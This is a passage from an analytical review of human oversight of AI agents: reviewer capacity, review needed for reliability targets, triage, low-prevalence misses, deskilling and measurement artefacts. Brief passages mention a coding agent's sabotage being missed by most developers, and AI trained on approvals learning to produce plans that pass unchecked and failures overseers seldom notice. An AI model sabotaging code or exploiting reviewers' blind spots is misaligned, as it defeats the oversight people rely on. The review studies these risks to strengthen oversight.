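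In a few experiments, one person has supervised several machines. In *Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019), an operator guided simulated robots as they pushed objects around. The robots succeeded in 70% of 40 runs when the operator guided one at a time, and in 60% of 40 runs when the operator guided four at once. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size. Even if the difference is real, many managers would accept it, because guiding four robots at once takes a quarter of the operator's time per run if every run lasts the full five minutes allowed.

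Studies of larger fleets have produced conflicting results. *GURU* (2026) cites a 2023 field study by Adams and colleagues in which one person supervised 100 robots of different kinds, but repeatedly crossed the threshold for overload. Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024), in *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, tested pilots from the drone delivery company Wing in a simulator. The pilots supervised fleets designed to have either 25 to 30 or 80 to 100 drones in the air, while other aircraft came close and the weather worsened. Their estimated workload, based on sensors for heart rate, eye movements and other signals, stayed mostly in the normal range and did not differ significantly between the two fleet sizes.

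These results are too weak to debunk the theory that more aircraft make pilots perform worse, although the Wing report says they do. The large-fleet data came from six pilots who had all already done a session with the smaller fleet, so practice may have hidden some of the extra load. The unexpected events were other aircraft and bad weather, not faults in the drones, so the experiment can't show how many drone errors a pilot would miss. It does suggest that counting machines is a poor way to measure load. Wing's drones handle most problems themselves, and a decision to pause flights in high winds covers 90 drones as easily as 30. In the capacity condition, V should therefore be the number of decisions a person has to make.

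US rules for small civil drones don't yet reflect this. According to *GURU*, one person may fly only one drone at a time without a waiver. This sets a sharp legal threshold at one drone, although the evidence shows no abrupt change in performance there.

### One developer running several agents

Some software developers now run several coding agents at once. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people who do this regularly, most commonly with three agents at a time. They then built a dashboard that shows what each agent is doing and which one needs an answer, and tested it with 16 developers on short coding tasks. With the dashboard, developers averaged a peak of 3.25 agents at once, compared with 2.31 without it, and finished 5.7 of six tasks instead of 4.2. They did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents.

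The researchers didn't count missed errors, so developers could have finished more work while checking it less well, just as well, or better. Participants could more easily see which agent was waiting for them, but that didn't necessarily help them judge whether its code was right.

Reading speed suggests the limit may be close. Long and colleagues cite estimates that an agent writes 140 to 200 lines of code a minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40. At those rates, a person needs three and a half to ten minutes to read what one agent writes in a minute. Agents also spend time planning and running tests, so the real ratio is lower, but someone using three agents can hardly be reading everything they write.

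*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) compares this with span of control, the number of people one manager can supervise effectively, and says researchers have yet to establish the equivalent number for AI agents. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026) predicts that spans will first widen as AI takes over routine work, then level off if each subordinate still requires a fixed amount of decision-making. Nobody has tested that yet. A direct test would give reviewers two, four, eight and 16 agents, plant the same share of errors in each agent's work, and count how many the reviewers catch.

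### How much review does a reliability target require?

The most detailed estimate comes from *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 16 AI systems on past cases. Each system answered 750 questions about patient records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan, and reported its confidence in each answer. The researchers used half of the cases to choose a confidence cut-off for each system and the other half to test it. Answers above the cut-off would be accepted automatically, and the rest would go to a clinician.

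On their own, the systems were right in 66% to 76% of the cases used to choose the cut-offs. To show with statistical confidence that at least 76% of final answers would be right, 14 of the 16 systems had to send between 21% and 68% of cases to a clinician. One had to send every case, and one failed the test with the cut-off chosen for it. For a target of 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of cases.

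That steep rise over nine percentage points of reliability follows almost entirely from the test's setup. No clinicians reviewed cases, so Chatrath and colleagues assumed that 90% of reviewed cases would end up right. They also chose each cut-off to exceed the target by five points, so a target of 85% required 90%, the most that full review could deliver. With better reviewers, the steep part of the curve would move to a higher target.

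The assumption that 90% of cases are right after clinicians review them may also be too generous. If half of the cases sent to clinicians were already right and clinicians left those alone, they would have to correct 80% of the wrong ones to reach 90%. People caught 39% of silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment and 54% of wrong answers in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' final study. Trained clinicians checking questions in their own field may well do better.

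The test measured how well a system's confidence indicates which answers to check. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate (72.8% and 72.5%), but GPT-5.4 had to send 39% of cases to a clinician and Sonnet 5 only 30%, mainly because Sonnet 5's confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence values, so few cut-offs were possible, and the only one that met the requirement sent every case to review. When confidence is this coarse, the amount of review can change in large steps rather than gradually.

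### Choosing what to check

A good risk signal also helps a team that can't review everything. Suppose the shop's reviewers get 64 changes but only have time for 32, and sorting by risk puts 80% of the errors in those 32. They miss 1.66 errors on average, compared with 2.24 if they choose 32 at random and 1.28 if they had time for all 64. Sorting also makes the kink less sharp, because the first changes to go unreviewed are the least risky.

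*Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) goes further and proves that, once experts evaluate a limited number of examples, a rule for passing tasks to experts can meet a quality requirement with a known level of confidence. If the AI isn't good enough, the rule can pass every task to the experts. The guarantee holds only if the experts have time for the tasks they receive, so in a busy week the team would also need the capacity condition to hold.

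Shi and DiFranzo would focus attention on actions that are hard to reverse, uncertain, or likely to affect people other than the user. This seems sensible because it also accounts for how much harm an error would do. But Bartolucci and Vivo point out that attackers who learn which cases get little scrutiny under a fixed rule can stay just below the threshold, and suggest checking some low-risk cases at random. Random checks also let the team estimate what it is missing.

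### Letting machines do the first check

Monperrus responds more radically to the shortage of human attention, arguing that agents should review the code themselves. An agent can keep the whole file, its tests and its history in view, and it applies the same scrutiny at any time. If reviewing capacity grows as fast as the work, the capacity condition need never fail. Naito objects that somebody must then check the reviewing agent, at least where a person is accountable for the result. That objection is weaker for software than for court filings, because tests and other mechanical checks can settle many questions about code, and Naito's argument excludes work that can be checked mechanically.

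One compromise is to have a machine screen everything and pass suspicious items to people. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026) analyses such a screen, with an AI model as the second reviewer, and identifies the main risk as errors that the screen accepts, because they never reach the second review. False alarms also matter, because they take up reviewers' time. Suppose a screen checks all 320 of the shop's changes and flags 90% of the 16 faulty ones and 5% of the sound ones. People receive about 30 changes, which they have time to review, and find 60% of the errors among them. The day's missed errors fall from 15.04 to 7.36. But if the screen flags 20% of the sound changes, people receive about 75 and have time for fewer than half, so missed errors fall only to about 12.3.

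Automated checks could probably catch many more errors. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of them, evidence against the error was already in the record before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The AI model that annotated the runs had the information that each one had failed, which made the evidence easier to find than it would be during a run. Still, much of it was available to a separate automated checker, which would not have taken up anyone's time.

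But a warning only helps if someone acts on it. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% missed sabotage by their coding agent. Even when a monitor displayed an explicit warning, 56% accepted the malicious code. It may be better for the clearest warnings to block the change until someone has dealt with them.

### Limiting what comes in

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) observes that reviewers don't gain capacity just because a fleet of agents can produce more patches. A team can respond by producing fewer. If the shop limits its agents to 32 changes a day, reviewers still catch 60% of errors, and about 0.64 errors a day get through. But the other 288 changes wait or never get written, so the limit may not be worthwhile if most of them would have been useful and harmless.

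The case for limits is stronger where anyone can submit work. In December 2025, the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. If examiners had just enough time to review November's applications, they would have had time for only about 37% of December's. A sudden surge can therefore cause a sudden loss of oversight, even if the catch rate falls only gradually as workload grows past what reviewers can handle.

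Naito proves that if the review load grows by a constant percentage each year and reviewing capacity grows by only a constant amount, the load will eventually exceed capacity. With 30% annual growth in load and capacity otherwise fixed, doubling the number of reviewers delays that moment by 2.6 years, and permanently cutting the load by 95% delays it by 11.4 years. Halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time left, but this too only postpones the overload. Preventing it would require the load to stop growing or capacity to grow by at least the same percentage each year. The proof is sound, but few things grow by 30% a year indefinitely, and AI-assisted review might raise capacity just as quickly.

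People can get around a limit on the number of items by submitting fewer but larger ones. A patent application with fifty claims and 120 pages takes far longer to examine than one with three claims and ten pages. Naito therefore proposes limiting the total load, estimated from features that a clerk or a program can count, such as pages, claims and citations. In simulations with assumed growth rates, this limit postponed the overload by a median of three years compared with only strengthening review. The advantage disappeared in most simulations if the limit's effect faded within about six years, as it might if applicants learned to write applications that had a low estimated load but still took a long time to read.

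## Can growing trust and lost practice turn a slow decline into a sudden one?

An overloaded review team can recover by hiring people or accepting less work, but recovery may be harder if the reviewers have stopped checking and lost the skill to do it, because a lighter workload won't bring the skill back.

### How a decline could feed on itself

The argument is that growing trust and lost practice reinforce each other. When an AI is reliable, people have little reason to check its work. People who check less get less practice at finding errors. As they get worse at this, each check achieves less, so they have even less reason to check.

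Suppose the online shop's reviewers spend 15 minutes on each change and catch 60% of errors (all numbers here are invented). If 5% of changes contain an error, they catch one about every 8 hours of review. If the assistant improves and only 1% of changes contain an error, they catch one about every 42 hours. If the reviewers then get out of practice and catch only 30% of errors, that rises to about 83 hours. Cutting back on review looks more reasonable at each stage.

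A loop like this doesn't have to end in collapse. Suppose that after an upgrade, reviewers skip 10% of the changes they used to read. The lost practice leads them to skip another 5%, then another 2.5%, and so on, until they skip about 20% in total. The loop has doubled the decline, but the decline then stops. In general, if each percentage point of decline causes g further points, the total is

total decline = initial decline/(1 − g), if g is below 1

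If g is above 1, each round of decline is larger than the last (10 points, then 12, then 14.4 if g is 1.2), and checking keeps falling until hardly anyone checks anything. A tipping point therefore requires g to exceed 1 over at least part of the range. This could happen if reviewers lose little skill when they skip one change in ten, but a lot when they already read only a few and start skipping most of those.

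The value of g also determines how hard it is to recover. When g is below 1, reversing the original cause gradually reverses the decline. Past a tipping point, a manager can restore the old delegation level, but the reviewers will still lack the skill they lost. Their checks will find little, which gives them a reason to stop checking again. The manager would have to require the checks, or retrain the reviewers, until checking became worthwhile again.

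A missed error can slow the loop if it causes visible damage, because people may then become more careful, as participants in *Looks Fine to Me* seemed to after a visible failure. But silent defects may not surface for months, if at all.

Some evidence supports the first link, from trust to less checking. Experienced users of Claude Code turn on auto-approve more often than new users, although better models may explain part of the difference. The other links need separate evidence.

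### When errors become rare

When an AI makes fewer errors, the remaining ones may be easier to miss. Psychologists have studied this with visual search, in which people look for a target among other items. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff asked 20 young adults to look for a tool, such as a hammer, among pictures of toys, birds, clothes and food. Half of them could press a key to correct their previous answer.

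| Share of searches with a tool | Tools missed, no corrections | Tools missed, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

People had apparently noticed many of the tools they "missed" but had pressed the usual key too quickly. When they could undo an answer, they corrected most of those misses, much as Railway's 48-hour delay gives customers time to cancel a deletion. But hasty key presses can't be the whole explanation, because other researchers found the effect persisted when people had to wait before answering.

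The results also include a rough test for a tipping point. Half the participants started with common targets and ended with rare ones, and the other half did the reverse. The order made no systematic difference, so people who had got used to rare targets did not stay bad at finding common ones. The session lasted only 80 minutes, too short to show what years of rare errors would do.

The best evidence on the shape of the decline comes from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players search X-ray images of luggage for 78 kinds of forbidden item. According to Medical Xpress' *Screeners miss the really rare stuff* (2013), players found 92% of items whose kind appeared in more than 1% of bags, but only 27% of those whose kind appeared in fewer than 0.15%. They missed the rare kinds even though half of the bags contained something forbidden, which gave them good reason to stay alert. People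 reviewing the work of an AI tool that makes many small errors and an occasional disastrous one could similarly catch the small errors and miss the disastrous one.

In *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, Mitroff and Biggs found that a smooth logarithmic curve closely fitted the game data across items (adjusted R² of 0.92), although those two averages alone suggest a sudden drop. On this curve, the detection rate falls by the same number of percentage points each time an item becomes half as common, so it falls as much between frequencies of 1% and 0.5% as between 0.2% and 0.1%. On a chart with a linear axis, the curve would slope gently for common items and steeply for items with a frequency close to zero, with no break in between.

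People still miss fewer targets in total when targets are rarer. At the rates in Fleck and Mitroff's table, people without corrections would miss 50 tools in 1,000 searches when half of the searches contain one, and only about six when 2% do. The benefit may be much smaller for very rare errors. If players missed an item 8% of the time and it appeared in 1% of bags, 0.8 would get through per 1,000 bags. If they missed an item 73% of the time and it appeared in 0.15% of bags, 1.1 would get through. This comparison exaggerates the problem because it applies group averages to items at the edge of each group. Still, an AI could make a particular error several times less often without greatly reducing how often that error reaches users.

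*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to measure what changes when targets become rare. People became much less willing to report a target (by 1.80 standard deviations), but their ability to tell targets from other items did not change detectably. The shift grew roughly in line with the difference in target prevalence, with no sign of a threshold, although few of the studies tested prevalence below 1%. Professionals showed about the same shift as novices.

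The true effect is probably smaller than 1.80, since the smaller studies reported the largest shifts. The measured effect was also larger when people learned after every search whether they had been right. People who review AI output seldom get such immediate feedback, so Caruso and colleagues' average may overstate the effect on them.

Inattention may matter too. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. If they are right, shortening review sessions would help more than asking reviewers to be stricter.

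All of this research concerns quick searches of pictures, and it may not carry over to reading code or reports. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that the effect applied to radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, and cited a 2003 study in which rarity made no significant difference to radiologists' accuracy. Later work, however, found the effect in trained radiologists. Rare AI errors are probably harder for overseers to catch, but how much harder is uncertain. Detection also seems to recover when errors become common again, so rarity alone would produce a steep decline rather than a tipping point.

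### Working without the AI again

A tipping point would be more likely if people lost skills that take a long time to rebuild. Most of the direct evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use an AI tool that marks suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined records from four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021 and then used it only on some days. The study compared procedures done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced and the three months after. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed doctors at three Norwegian clinics before,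 during and after a period with AI.

| | Poland | Norway, experienced doctors | Norway, less experienced doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 6 | 7 |
| What counts as a find | At least one adenoma or cancer | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more | Same |
| Before AI | 28.4% of 795 procedures | 28.3% of 1,075 | 31.9% of 678 |
| With AI | not part of the comparison | 26.7% of 1,088 | 39.5% of 651 |
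| Without AI, later | 22.4% of 648 | 27.2% of 1,045 | 36.3% of 476 |
| Odds ratio, later against before (95% interval) | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

The Polish doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so a fall of six percentage points within months is striking. But the study was not randomized, and *Augmentation or erosion?* lists other possible explanations, including the season, changes over time and a different mix of patients. The later patients were a little younger, which tends to lower the rate, and more of them were men, which tends to raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for both, but they divided age into only two groups, under 60 and 60 or over.

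According to The Hospitalist, the researchers were surprised that the fall was larger in centres with higher starting rates. Chance would produce the same pattern, because a centre that has an unusually good few months usually looks worse in the next few. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per procedure as before (0.063 against 0.062), so any loss may have mainly affected smaller or less dangerous growths.

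The Norwegian results count against a large, lasting loss. The Polish odds ratio of 0.69 lies below the Norwegian interval for experienced doctors, although the two intervals overlap. Pedersen and colleagues planned the comparison in advance and used more procedures, but every doctor went through the phases in the same order, and three of the less experienced doctors did only 14 to 25 procedures in the last phase. The AI also didn't help the experienced doctors find more polyps, so they may have barely relied on it and had little to lose when it was removed.

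The two studies may also measure different things. The Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors no longer had it. The Polish doctors may have got used to waiting for a mark on the screen, a habit that could fade once the tool was gone for good. Such a habit would explain the differing results better than a permanent loss of skill, but neither study tested this.

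People who learn with AI might never acquire the skill, although the evidence is mixed. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with AI later performed better, but the study followed only six people. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, cite an experiment in which students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 17% lower than a control group on an exam taken without it. Students whose version gave hints instead of answers showed no such loss. How people use AI may therefore matter more than how often they use it.

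### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who supervise an agent gradually lose the abilities that supervision requires, because they have fewer occasions to look for evidence, question a claim or do the underlying work. People therefore end up least prepared for the cases that most need them, such as rare and unfamiliar failures.

Oversight could also weaken through a second feedback loop, which doesn't require lost skill or any intent by developers. Developers often train AI systems on people's reactions or judge them by approval rates. A tired overseer may approve a confident, easily skimmed plan without checking it closely. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training can favour similar plans that are even easier to approve without thought. The system could also learn which failures its overseers seldom notice.

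One of three opposing views that Mitchell and colleagues answer is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to adjust. But the case of the Norwegian doctors suggests that the effects can be modest, at least when people still do most of the work themselves. Much of the evidence for damage comes from self-reports and from studies of tasks such as essay writing, and neither measures how many of an agent's errors people catch.

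Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the view that better explanations and records will solve the problem, but point out that people need judgement and energy to use an explanation, and that no display will make a reviewer less tired. The small study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues somewhat supports them, because a better display made people faster and more confident but didn't help them catch more wrong answers.

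The third objection is that well-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary. The reply is that nobody has shown this, and that training on human preferences is a poor way to align AI if the people giving those preferences have stopped paying attention. That seems right, but much better AI could still make weaker oversight acceptable, depending on how much harm the remaining errors do.

The argument gives reasons to expect a feedback loop but no estimate of its strength, so it can't show whether oversight would settle at a lower level or collapse.

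### A simulated collapse

Park and colleagues put numbers on the loop. Their model has two quantities that change over time, human capability H and the share of tasks that people delegate D. AI capability K stays fixed, and all three run from 0 to 1. The equations are

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = D(1 − D)[γ(K − H) + δD̄]

In the first equation, people learn from the tasks they keep and forget in proportion to what they delegate. People with little skill learn slowly because learning depends on H, but a small constant ε ensures that learning never stops completely. In the second, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are (K above H) and when others delegate a lot (D̄ is the average level of delegation). The other Greek letters set the speed of each process.

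Park and colleagues then simulated 100 people over 200 steps, with some random variation, and repeated this 50 times for each level of AI capability.

| AI capability (K) | Average human capability at the end |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.045 |

The simulated people begin with a capability of about 0.8 and delegate about 10% of their tasks. If the AI's capability is below 0.80, it is worse than they are, so they have little reason to delegate. They keep practising and improving, which extends their lead. If the AI's capability is 0.90, it is better than they are from the start. People delegate more and forget more, which widens the AI's lead and gives them a reason to delegate still more. Social pressure speeds up this cycle.

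The threshold is therefore close to 0.8 largely because people start at that level of capability. In a supplementary analysis, Park and colleagues start them at 0.95 with only 2% of tasks delegated, and human capability then stays near 1 for every level of AI capability below 1. The threshold is robust to the other settings they varied, staying between about 0.82 and 0.92 when they changed the speeds of learning and forgetting, social pressure and the range of tasks the AI could do.

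Another important assumption is that people learn nothing from a task they delegate. Someone who carefully reviews an AI's work presumably gets some practice. In the space capsule experiment, students who had used aids were no worse at diagnosing faults once the aids were removed. If review preserved even part of people's skill, the loop would be weaker and might not cause a sudden decline.

The claim that the collapse is practically irreversible also looks too strong. Park and colleagues write that people with no capability would need about 2,000 time units to reach 0.5 after the AI disappeared. That is far too long for their own equation. With their values (α = 0.05, ε = 0.01) and no delegation, the solution is

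time = ln[(0.51/0.5)/0.01]/(0.05 × 1.01) ≈ 92 units

Learning starts very slowly but speeds up as people improve, so recovery takes less than half the length of the simulation. Keeping delegation down for that long would be the hard part, because if the AI were still available with a capability of 0.90, people in the model who had barely begun to relearn would have a strong incentive to delegate again.

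The threshold appears in this simulation, but nobody has observed it in real people. Park and colleagues describe it as a hypothesis that follows from the model's structure. Their real data only help set the rates of learning and forgetting. For medicine, the forgetting rate comes from the Polish colonoscopy study alone, and a single before-and-after comparison fits a gradual decline just as well as the start of a collapse. Park and colleagues also fitted the model to school mathematics scores in 15 countries, but many things besides technology affect those scores.

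They estimate AI capability by dividing a model's benchmark scores by those of human experts, which puts GPT-4 at 0.86 in March 2023 and later models at 0.94 or more. If both the threshold and this measure were right, people would have been working with AI beyond the threshold for more than three years. Their model doesn't specify how long a step lasts in real time, so a collapse could still come, but the prediction is also hard to test.

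### Breaking the loop

No field study appears to have observed a tipping point in human oversight, or a failure to recover after people delegated less. The Norwegian trial came closest to testing for either, because it measured doctors again after the AI was gone, and it found no lasting loss. But hardly anyone has looked for these effects, and a proper test would have to follow people through years of heavy delegation and then through a return to doing more themselves.

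In the meantime, organisations can guard against the loop. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI and rotation between assisted and unassisted work. In Park and colleagues' simulation with an AI capability of 0.90, doing 20% of tasks without AI raises final human capability by 92%, from 0.16 to 0.31, which is still well below the starting level of 0.8. Doing 40% without AI raises it only to 0.53.

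The Polish centres already had something like rotation, since doctors did nearly half of their later procedures without AI, but their detection rate in those procedures still fell. If the fall was real, alternating between assisted and unassisted work isn't enough by itself to maintain skill. Doctors might also need to find out what they missed, which they don't learn from ordinary work without AI.

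Planted errors can show reviewers how well they catch mistakes. Many countries require airport scanners to project fake weapons into images of real bags from time to time, and screeners who spot one learn at once that it was fake. In the United States, screeners whose results fall below a standard must retrain. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. Students searched for a letter that appeared in 10% of displays, and the researchers mixed in extra displays that always contained it. In one eye-tracking experiment, the extra displays raised the share of real targets that students found from 68% to 76%. The students looked sooner at items that resembled the planted targets, but didn't inspect more of each display.

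When students searched for two letters but the planted displays contained only one of them, they got better at finding that letter but not the other. A software team that planted only reversed comparisons might therefore train its reviewers to find little else. It would need to vary the planted errors and keep adding new kinds, especially silent ones.

Planting errors also has drawbacks. Suppose the online shop has five real errors in 1,000 changes. To make errors appear in about 5% of changes, it would have to plant around 47 more, have people review them, and make sure none reached the live system. People may also start to see errors that aren't there. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and those also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast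 Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan. Mitchell and colleagues add that results from planted errors can become a way to judge employees, who may then learn to pass the test instead of doing the job well.

Asking reviewers a different question may be an easier remedy. In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, people picked the item most similar to the target in every display, even when no target was there, and their tendency to miss rare targets shrank dramatically. A reviewer could similarly name the riskiest line in every change. But when other researchers then asked people whether the item they had picked was really a target, the effect came back. The reviewer would still have to test the line, or pass it to someone else, before deciding that it was fine.

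Planted errors would be useful even if they didn't improve anyone's performance. A team might cut its delegation back to an earlier level and find that its reviewers still caught fewer planted errors than they had at that level before. If only retraining helped, the team would have the first real evidence of a tipping point.

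## Can the choice of measure create or hide a threshold?

Two teams could plant the same errors, catch the same ones, and still disagree about whether their oversight had collapsed. Whether a decline looks gradual or sudden depends on the units a team uses to measure delegation, how it scores success, whether it averages results across people, and who chooses to delegate more.

### Ranks are not distances

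Suppose the online shop tries five settings for its assistant, from the least delegation to the most. All of the numbers are invented.

| Setting | Minutes between checks | Actions between checks | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 80% |
| B | 20 | 40 | 75% |
| C | 30 | 60 | 70% |
| D | 70 | 65 | 50% |
| E | 80 | 85 | 45% |

On a chart that spaces the settings evenly, the catch rate falls by 5 points at every step except from C to D, where it falls by 20, which looks like a collapse. The same data plotted against minutes form a straight line that falls by half a point per minute. When the data are plotted against actions, the catch rate falls by a quarter of a point per action, except between C and D, where it falls by 4 points per action. The last two charts differ because the assistant spends most of the extra 40 minutes at setting D running tests, so it takes only five more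 actions than at C.

A ranking gives no reason to prefer one of these charts, which is why the 2014 meta-analysis of automation experiments could not establish whether its trade-off was linear. Real units don't determine which chart to use either, since minutes and actions are both reasonable. Minutes make more sense if reviewers forget what the agent was doing, and actions if they lose track of what it has changed. A team should choose the axis before it sees the results, because afterwards it can often find one that produces the shape it expected.

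Stretching an axis can create or remove a kink, but it can't remove a true jump, because the catch rate still changes abruptly between points on either side of the jump, however close together they are. A team that has measured only five settings can't tell a jump from a steep decline, because its points are too far apart.

A logarithmic axis can also make a steady rise look sudden. Anthropic's chart of how often people turn on full auto-approve puts the number of sessions on such an axis, so the distance from 10 sessions to 100 is the same as from 100 to 1,000. If the rate rose by one percentage point every 35 sessions, it would rise by about 2.6 points over the first distance and 26 over the second.

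Ratings have this problem on the vertical axis. Suppose half of the reviewers at one setting rate their confidence at 5 out of 5 and the other half at 2, while everyone at another setting chooses 4. The averages are 3.5 and 4. But if the team counts a 5 as 8, because it represents much more confidence than a 4, the averages become 5 and 4, and the order reverses. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025), a study of survey data, points out that when a scale only ranks answers, researchers can assign any numbers that preserve the order, and their choice can change even the sign of an effect. Counting caught errors avoids this particular problem.

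### All-or-nothing scores

If reviewers catch each error independently with probability c, they catch all of n errors with probability cⁿ. For ten errors, that gives:

| Catch rate | Errors caught on average | Chance of catching all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |

When the catch rate falls from 90% to 80%, reviewers miss one more of every ten errors, but their chance of a perfect record falls by more than two thirds. The last column is the right measure if a single missed error would leak the customers' data, but it doesn't show that the reviewers had reached a breaking point.

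The two measures can be more informative together. If half of the reviewers caught every error and the other half caught none, the catch rate and the chance of catching all ten errors would both be 50%. If each error were caught independently, the chance of catching all ten would be about 0.1%, so a team that found 50% would know that the errors were not independent and that a few people were probably catching most of them.

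A pass mark has a similar effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, shows how a score that changes smoothly can produce an apparent cliff when researchers record only whether it exceeds a cut-off. Suppose an auditor plants ten errors and requires a team to catch at least 75% of them. A team with a true catch rate of 80% passes 68% of the time, and a team with a rate of 70% passes 38% of the time. With 100 planted errors, the figures are 91% and 16%. The larger audit measures the catch rate more accurately, but its pass rates look more like a threshold.

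AI researchers had a long dispute about whether the choice of measure can create a threshold. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described emergent abilities, which larger language models have but small ones lack, so nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the small models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of these sudden gains came from the scoring. A model's answer to a sum usually counted as right only if every digit was right, so steady improvement on individual digits looked like a sudden ability to do arithmetic. The same answers from the GPT-3 models showed steady improvement when scored by how far they were from the correct ones. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scores, both all-or-nothing.

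Schaeffer and colleagues also found that some small models had seemed unable to do sums only because the tests were too short to detect their rare successes. Researchers studying oversight could make the same mistake. If reviewers have a 0.1% chance of catching all ten errors in each session, a study of 50 sessions has a 95% chance of recording no perfect session, and the reviewers would seem to have lost the ability completely.

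Later work supported part of this argument and contradicted the rest. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models and plotted their test results against their training loss, a measure of how badly they predicted text. On exam questions and mathematics problems, the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved gradually. In the terms used for oversight, this is a kink rather than a jump. On the exam questions, the kink remained when the researchers measured the probability that a model gave to the right answer, which can vary continuously.

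*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that a formula for detecting jumps can miss one. Schaeffer and colleagues used an index that divides the total rise in score by a typical change between neighbouring models. If four models of increasing size score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the total rise is 85 points and the typical change is 10, so the index is 8.5. That is too low to count as emergence, even though the largest model scores 70 points more than the next largest. A 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, concludes that the choice of score explains some but not all of the reported jumps.

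A team that sees its catch rate collapse should therefore check whether finer measures change as abruptly. It could look at how long people took to notice each error, or how likely they thought the work was to contain one. If people gradually take longer to notice errors, the catch rate can still drop suddenly once they start to miss a deadline.

### Sudden changes in a smooth average

Suppose five reviewers each catch 80% of errors until the agent's work between checks becomes too long for them, and 20% after that. Their limits are 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 minutes. The team's average catch rate is 80% up to 20 minutes, then falls by 12 percentage points each time the interval between checks passes a reviewer's limit. With 500 reviewers whose limits were spread evenly over the same range, each reviewer's drop would lower the average by only 0.12 points, and the curve would look smooth. A manager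 could reasonably conclude that adding a few minutes between checks would barely lower the team's catch rate, but each reviewer whose limit lay within those minutes would go from catching 80% of errors to catching 20%.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found this pattern in AI models. They trained hundreds of small models, varying their size and the random choices made during training, and tested them on sums longer than any they had trained on. At many sizes, the models split into a group that did well and a group that did badly. As size increased, more models joined the successful group, so average accuracy rose fairly smoothly even though the most common result jumped. The two groups also appeared when the models were scored on a continuous scale, so the scoring had not created them. Some of the underlying change was abrupt, because the successful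 group appeared suddenly once models reached a minimum size.

People's learning curves can hide similar differences. The Psychonomic Society's *Power Steps to Perfection* describes data on four practice tasks in which the group average closely followed a smooth curve, but the data for individuals looked considerably different. It also warns that smooth curves often fit data that seem to contain steps just as well, and that identifying real steps takes very many observations.

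Plotting each reviewer separately therefore helps only if each person is tested on enough errors. To detect a fall from 80% to 30% in one reviewer's catch rate between two settings, a team would need to plant at least a dozen errors at each setting. With fewer, chance can produce a convincing drop. If a reviewer's true catch rate is 50% throughout and each setting has ten errors, the results at two neighbouring settings will differ by at least 30 percentage points about a quarter of the time. If researchers aligned the reviewers' results at each person's largest drop, they would make chance variation look like a threshold.

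### People choose how much to delegate

Outside experiments, people who delegate a lot usually differ from those who delegate little. Suppose delegating more lowers every reviewer's score by 20 points, but experienced reviewers delegate more.

| | Low delegation | High delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate of experienced reviewers | 70% | 50% |
| Catch rate of new reviewers | 40% | 20% |
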